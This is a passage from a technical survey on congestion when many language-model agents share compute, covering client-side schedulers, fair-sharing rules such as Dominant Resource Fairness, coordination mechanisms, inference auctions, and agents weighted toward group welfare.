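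These ratios depend on conditions that a real cluster would not have. All the agents in a group ran the same model with the same prompt, and there was no queue. Agents working for different customers would have different prompts, which might spread their choices, as different numbers did for Sol and Gemini, or have no effect, as with Haiku. The models' behaviour also varied between repeats of the same test. When Luna did not know that A was working, it sent 27% to 52% of its requests to A across four repeats in October 2026.

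### Choosing a time under a price

None of these agents faced a price that rose with load, and most chose only where to send a job or whether to take part. Experiments on timing come mainly from transport and household energy.

In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose when to leave for work on each of 40 days. They all had to pass a bottleneck that let through one vehicle per minute, so a planner could have avoided any queue by spacing them a minute apart. The agents remembered earlier trips, and the delays caused by crowding gave them a reason to spread out. Some noticed the congestion but failed to adjust their timing successfully. Without a rule that made them reluctant to change, the agents overreacted and left far too much spare time.

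Huang and colleagues did include a price in another experiment, where agents competing for a limited supply of cheap GPU hours could pay a fee to secure a place in the queue. Two agents could end up favouring each other's jobs and delaying everyone else's. Paying for priority changes who waits but does not necessarily reduce demand for the cheap hours.

*COAST* (2026) is closer in form to the scheduling problem. It models cluster jobs as players that choose start times, with a congestion penalty based on the square of the load in each time slot. But a central platform computes the start times, so the jobs' owners make no choices to compare with a planner's.

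The best evidence that language-model agents can respond to prices comes from single households. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) gave agents half-hourly electricity prices and asked them to schedule household appliances. Over a week, the agents achieved 96.7–98.0% of the savings that a perfect schedule would have made, with savings measured against a simple off-peak timer.

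If many agents followed the price that well, they could crowd into the same hours. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) gives the cheapest schedule for one home on a real day in October 2025. The car starts charging at 00:15, the washing machine starts at 02:30 and the dishwasher at 02:45. Other homes with the same prices and similar appliances would get much the same times. Neither household experiment measured that combined load, because each agent scheduled one home at prices that its choices could not change.

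## Tests of coordination: schedulers, auctions and changed objectives

Besides giving each agent its own random number, researchers have tried to reduce crowding with schedulers, auctions and new objectives for the agents. None of their tests measured the peak ratio, so the gains they report are mostly in finished jobs or in value to users.

### Eleven coding agents on one account

On 15 April 2026, researchers started 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic account. Three failed after connection errors, having used about 45,000 tokens each. According to *HiveMind*, the service had enough capacity for all 11, and starting the agents five seconds apart, a total delay of 50 seconds, would have prevented all three failures. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers do not report a run with staggered starts.

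One scheduler sits between the agents and the model service, so the agents need no changes. It limits how many requests can be in progress at once, with a default of five for Anthropic's service, and makes the rest wait. The limit rises by half a request at a time while responses are fast, and halves when responses slow down or an error occurs. If the service refuses or drops a request, the scheduler resends it, so the only effect on the agent is a longer wait. The pause before resending roughly doubles with each attempt and includes a random part.

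The researchers tested the scheduler on a mock service with simulated agents:

| Agents | Random errors per request | Failed without scheduler | Failed with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 10, with sudden delays | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11, imitating the April incident | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20, with a lower rate limit | 15% | 100% | 10% |

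The contrast would be smaller for most real agents, because each simulated agent stopped permanently at its first error. If 13% of requests fail at random, such an agent has a 25% chance of completing ten calls, even when no other agent is using the service. The simulation of the April incident lost eight of 11 agents, compared with three in the real incident.

In the tests without random errors, crowding caused the failures, but agents might have recovered if they had paused and tried again, as Google's sample code does. If agents retried independently, their requests could all arrive at once and hit the limit again, but no agents in the tests did this.

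The researchers also repeated the 11-agent test with parts of the scheduler switched off:

| Scheduler | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0 |
| Without the admission rule | 0 |
| Without tracking of rate limits | 0 |
| Without automatic changes to the admission limit | 1 |
| Without retries | 7 |
| Admission rule only | 9 |

The complete scheduler lost no agents in this test but lost two in the main test, so differences of one or two agents mean little. Retrying clearly mattered most, partly because this test had random errors, which spacing out requests cannot prevent. On two local model servers, all ten agents finished with or without the scheduler, because those servers queue extra requests instead of refusing them.

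*HiveMind* does not report peak load, although its admission rule caps the number of requests that one account can have in progress. Under this scheduling, the agents take longer to finish. At 50 requests per minute, 50 agents that make ten calls each need about ten minutes. The scheduler needs only the service's responses and rate-limit notices, so the account's owner can install it without asking the provider. It cannot control other accounts, whose agents may be crowding the same servers.

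### What a central scheduler has to be told

An operator can have one scheduler set where and when every job on the cluster runs. Agents then have no slots to choose, so the price of anarchy no longer applies. Any excess peak comes from poor forecasts or a poor algorithm, and better engineering can improve both.

But the scheduler still depends on what users tell it. Suppose 100 equal jobs arrive at 9 a.m. and the cluster has ten hourly slots left in the day. Ten jobs are urgent and must run in the first hour, while the other 90 can run at any time. If users report their deadlines honestly, the scheduler runs ten jobs an hour. If users falsely claim that 40 of the flexible jobs are urgent, a scheduler that meets every deadline has to run 50 jobs in the first hour, and the peak is five times as high as necessary. If the cluster can run only ten jobs an hour and the scheduler picks among the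 urgent claims at random, an average of two of the ten truly urgent jobs run in time.

Asking users to rate their jobs from 1 to 10 does not solve this, because they may always answer 10, as Lin and colleagues point out. Users have also gamed real schedulers. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides about a fair-sharing rule, mentions users who disguised one kind of work as another to get into less crowded slots, and others who added useless loops to their programs to make their machines look busy. A discount for jobs that can wait, like the ones OpenAI offers, at least makes users pay more if they falsely claim a job is urgent.

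### Sharing rules that remove the reward for lying

A scheduler can also divide capacity so that users gain nothing useful by exaggerating their needs. Under max-min fairness, every user gets an equal share, and whatever some users do not need goes to the others. With a single resource, a user who asks for too much gets at most extra capacity it cannot use.

Jobs usually need several resources, such as GPUs and ordinary processor cores. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one it holds the largest share of, and the rule makes those shares as equal as possible across users.

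Suppose a cluster has 100 GPUs and 1,000 cores. Each of team A's jobs needs 1 GPU and 40 cores. Team A's dominant resource is therefore cores, because each job uses 4% of them but only 1% of the GPUs. Each of team B's jobs needs 4 GPUs and 10 cores, so team B's dominant resource is GPUs, also at 4% per job. The rule lets each team run 20 jobs, which gives A 80% of the cores and B 80% of the GPUs. If the operator had given each team half the GPUs and half the cores, each could have run only 12 jobs.

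If team A falsely claims that its jobs need 80 cores each, the rule counts each job as 8% of the cores and grants A enough for only 10 jobs. A then holds 800 cores but only 10 GPUs, enough for 10 real jobs instead of the 20 it could have run if it had told the truth.

This protection weakens when demand changes from day to day. A scheduler that applies max-min fairness separately each day ignores that a team may have used very little the day before. Evening out the totals over time seems fairer, but it lets a team gain by misreporting its demand. Suppose three teams share 16 GPUs, and each could use all 16 on the days when it needs any. Each day, the scheduler makes the running totals of the teams that ask for GPUs as equal as possible.

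| Day | Teams that need GPUs | A's GPUs if it is honest | A's GPUs if it claims no need on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | B and C | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A and B | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | A and C | 5 | 8 |
| Total | | 23 | 24 |

A gives up its GPUs on day 1, which lets B get far ahead. The scheduler then gives everything to C on day 2, so A has priority over both teams afterwards. The gain is small, and A would have to foresee what the others will need.

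Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues show that rules of this kind, which adapt max-min fairness to changing demand, fail to guarantee users their entitled share, let users gain by misreporting, or both. *Karma* proposes a rule that gives users credits when others borrow their unused capacity. *Credit Fairness* (2026) compares several rules and lists the day-by-day version as one under which users cannot gain by misreporting, but not *Karma* or the other two rules that take the past into account.

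The owner of a training job cares more about when it finishes than about its share of GPUs at any moment. Themis, a 2020 scheduler for GPU clusters, therefore compares each job's finishing time with the time it would have needed on a fixed share of the cluster, and auctions free GPUs among the jobs furthest behind. Shockwave, a 2023 scheduler, also plans for jobs whose speed changes during training.

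All these schedulers need information about what each job requires and authority over every allocation. They are designed mainly to share capacity fairly, not to lower the peak. They can divide the busiest hour's capacity more fairly, but a sharing rule alone gives nobody a reason to move work out of that hour.

### Published ordering rules

An operator can also let agents choose their servers and change only the rules for the order in which each server runs its jobs. Christodoulou and colleagues call such a set of rules a coordination mechanism. The operator publishes the rules before any jobs arrive, and each server applies them using only information about its own jobs.

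In the load-balancing example with jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1, both large jobs could get stuck on one server because all the jobs there ran side by side. Suppose instead that each server runs its largest job first. The second large job would finish after 4 hours if it stayed, but after 2 if it moved, because it would run before the small jobs on the other server. It moves, a small job then moves the other way, and the peak falls to 3.

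Immorlica, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling*, list the worst-case ratios for pure equilibria on *m* identical servers:

| Order on each server | Worst-case peak ratio | With 24 servers |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs side by side | 2 − 2/(*m* + 1) | 1.92 |
| Random order | 2 − 2/(*m* + 1) | 1.92 |
| Shortest job first | 2 − 1/*m* | 1.96 |
| Longest job first | 4/3 − 1/(3*m*) | 1.32 |

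With 24 servers, running the longest job first therefore cuts the worst-case excess from 92% to 32%. The proof takes the jobs from largest to smallest. The largest job runs first on any server, so no other job can delay it. Only the largest can delay the second largest, and so on. Each job ends up on the server where it finishes soonest given the larger jobs, which is the schedule a simple central algorithm would produce. Ronald Graham had already shown how far that algorithm can be from the optimum. The worst case for two servers has jobs of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, for which the algorithm produces a peak of 7 instead of the optimal 6.

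Christodoulou and colleagues add tiny delays so that no job would finish at the same time on two servers. Each job then has a single best choice, so it has no reason to pick at random. This removes the mixed equilibria and their much higher worst case. Ignoring the delays, the ratio stays below 4/3.

In a real service, running the longest job first would make a chat request wait behind a training run, and an agent could move up the queue by padding its job. Running the shortest job first removes the reward for padding, but its worst case is slightly worse than with no ordering. Longest-first also relies on agents wanting to finish early. It can spread jobs over servers that start at the same time, but an agent that needs its results by morning may not care about its place in the queue at 3 a.m.

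Ordering rules can help even more when jobs run well on some servers and badly on others. Caragiannis (2018), in *Efficient coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling*, notes that the side-by-side rule has no worst-case limit in this case. He designed rules with a limit on the order of log *m*. These rules deliberately delay jobs on servers that suit them badly, so each server needs information about how fast a job would run on its best server.

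A later rule by Caragiannis and Fanelli shows how this works. In the earlier example, two jobs are stuck on each other's favourite servers, where they take ten hours instead of one. At its mildest setting, the new rule adds a delay that raises each job's wait on the wrong server from ten hours to about 32. A job that moved to the right server would wait about 15 hours, even with the other misplaced job still there. One job therefore moves, the other follows, and both finish after one hour with no added delay.

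This kind of delay might stop agents from settling on servers that have none of their text cached. These results are theorems about peak load or the last finishing time, and none of these papers tests the rules on a working cluster.

### Auctions and speed tiers

Prices could give users a reason to reveal how urgent their jobs are. In the inference auction that Harris and colleagues proposed in September 2026, each request carries a bid for moving from the back of the queue to the front. To preserve the savings from caching, the auction keeps requests with the same opening text together and uses the bids only to order these groups, highest average first. A single request that bids 5 would go ahead of a group of three that bid 6, 6 and 0, whose average is 4.

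Each user pays the value that its bids take away from others. Suppose two users bid 10 and 6 for unrelated requests. The higher bidder goes first and pays 6, and would pay the same after bidding 7 or 100. If it bid 5, it would pay nothing but go second, even though going first is worth 10 to it and costs only 6. Bidding the true value is therefore the best strategy.

Harris and colleagues tested the auction with invented bids on one GPU that had 1,024 requests waiting. The auction raised the total value to users by 12–18.6% over an order that also grouped similar requests but ignored bids, and by up to 100% when the urgent requests shared the same text. Average waits and cache use barely changed. The auction achieved about 80% of the value of ordering requests by bid alone, which loses much of the benefit of caching.

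Users with a fixed budget for many requests cannot always bid each request's full value, because they might run out of money too early. Harris and colleagues designed a program that scales down a user's bids to make the budget last. The order of requests does not change if everyone scales down by the same factor, but the wrong group may go first if one group of requests bids its full value and a competing group bids half. In simulations over 60 rounds, total value fell by about 10% on average.

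The auction reorders an existing queue, and the experiments did not measure whether it would lead agents to avoid busy periods. A request that bids zero pays nothing and still joins the queue. Among requests with no shared text, the payment for going first is the average of the other bids. That payment stays the same if the queue doubles in length with the same mix of bids. It rises with load only if users bid more because skipping a longer queue saves them more time. To run the auction, the provider must control the queue and collect a bid with each request. Harris and colleagues leave the problem of preventing users from coordinating their bids to later work.

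Speed tiers are simpler for users, who just choose between a fast and a slow service. In McDougall and Sankaralingam's model, faster answers need smaller batches, and each further gain in speed costs more than the last. Customers who pay extra get a less crowded batch. Customers sorted themselves by impatience, as the theory predicts, in 83% of the 105 configurations tested.

The model has no busy or quiet hours, so it gives no figure for peak load. A fast tier might increase the number of GPUs the seller needs, because its batches are smaller. A slow tier could lower the peak if the seller could run those requests later, as with OpenAI's background discounts.

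### Rationing a cluster without money

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a mechanism for groups that share a cluster without paying for it, such as university labs or teams in one company. In their model, one server can run one job per period. Each lab receives a new job every period, and some jobs are worth more to it than others. Jobs that do not run stay in the lab's queue, but each has a fixed chance of expiring, for example because a conference deadline passes.

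Under this mechanism, each lab reports how many important jobs it has waiting. With ten labs, "important" means the top tenth of that lab's own jobs. The server then goes to a random lab among those that reported at least one. The mechanism doesn't compare one lab's jobs with another's, so a lab cannot gain by rating all its jobs higher.

An honest lab receives an important job in about one period out of ten, but a lab could still claim to have one all the time. The mechanism guards against this by keeping a virtual account for every pair of labs. After each report, it estimates how much the report changes the other labs' future chances, compared with what an honest lab would report on average. For an honest lab, these effects tend to cancel out. If a lab causes another too much harm in total, it has to report zero jobs for a while.

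Lin and colleagues compare the result with an ideal in which each of the ten labs runs the most valuable tenth of its jobs. If jobs expire at once, no planner can guarantee every lab more than about 65% of that ideal, because in 35% of periods no lab has an important job and the server cannot save that time for later. If jobs can wait, the server uses those periods to clear the backlog, and the achievable share approaches 100% as jobs last longer. Over a long enough time, the mechanism gives every honest lab nearly the share that a fully informed planner could guarantee, even if all the other labs collude against it.

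This is a strong guarantee, but it is a theorem about one server and jobs of equal length, not a test on a cluster. The server never runs more than one job at a time, so excess demand leads to waiting and expired jobs rather than a higher peak load. The operator needs a fixed list of labs, the rate at which jobs expire and full control over access, but it does not need to know how much any job is worth. On a public service, a customer might get a second share by opening a second account.

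### Agents that give weight to the group

The remaining approach changes the agents' objectives. In *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) study *n* agents that each decide how much of a shared resource to request. An agent gains 1 from each unit it requests. Once total demand exceeds capacity, each additional unit also causes a total loss of *b*, split equally among the agents, where *b* is the severity of congestion.

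A selfish agent compares its gain of 1 with its own share of the damage, *b*/*n*. As long as *b* is smaller than *n*, it keeps asking for more, even if the group loses overall. Now suppose the agent gives a weight *q* to the group's average reward and 1 − *q* to its own. One more unit above capacity changes its own reward by 1 − *b*/*n* and the group's average by (1 − *b*)/*n*. The agent has no reason to add that unit if

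(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*/*n*) + *q*(1 − *b*)/*n* ≤ 0,

which simplifies to

*q* ≥ (*n* − *b*)/(*n* − 1).

With five agents, the threshold is 0.85 if *b* is 1.6 and 0.5 if *b* is 3. Agents need less concern for the group when congestion does more damage, because they bear part of that damage themselves.

The threshold is much higher in larger groups. With 100 agents and *b* at 1.6, it is 0.994, so agents would have to ignore their own interest almost completely. This is partly because the weight applies to the group's average reward, and one agent's request harms that average less as the group grows. If the same weight applied to the group's total reward instead, the threshold would fall by a factor of *b*, to about 0.62.

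Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the prediction with five small language models, using groups of five agents over 20 rounds. With *b* at 1.6, overload was frequent at low weights and fell sharply near 0.85, though with some models it began to fall at a lower weight. With *b* at 3, they tested only one model, which stopped overloading the resource once the weight reached 0.5.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether language models can judge the group's interest, because the models only helped propose possible requests. A formula scored each request using the known capacity and an estimate of the other agents' demand from past rounds, and the program picked the one with the best score. The results show how often demand exceeded capacity but not by how much, so they do not include peak demand.

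Every agent would need to know the capacity and the severity of congestion, and have a good estimate of what the others will request. Someone would also have to set the weight. A company can do that for its own agents, but a public service normally cannot inspect the objectives of its customers' agents. With five agents and *b* at 1.6, an agent that ignores the rule gains 0.68 from each extra unit above capacity, while each of the other four loses 0.32. The developer of a widely used model could build the weight into the model, but its customers' agents would then sometimes hold back work for the benefit of strangers, and a competitor could offer those customers agents without the weight.
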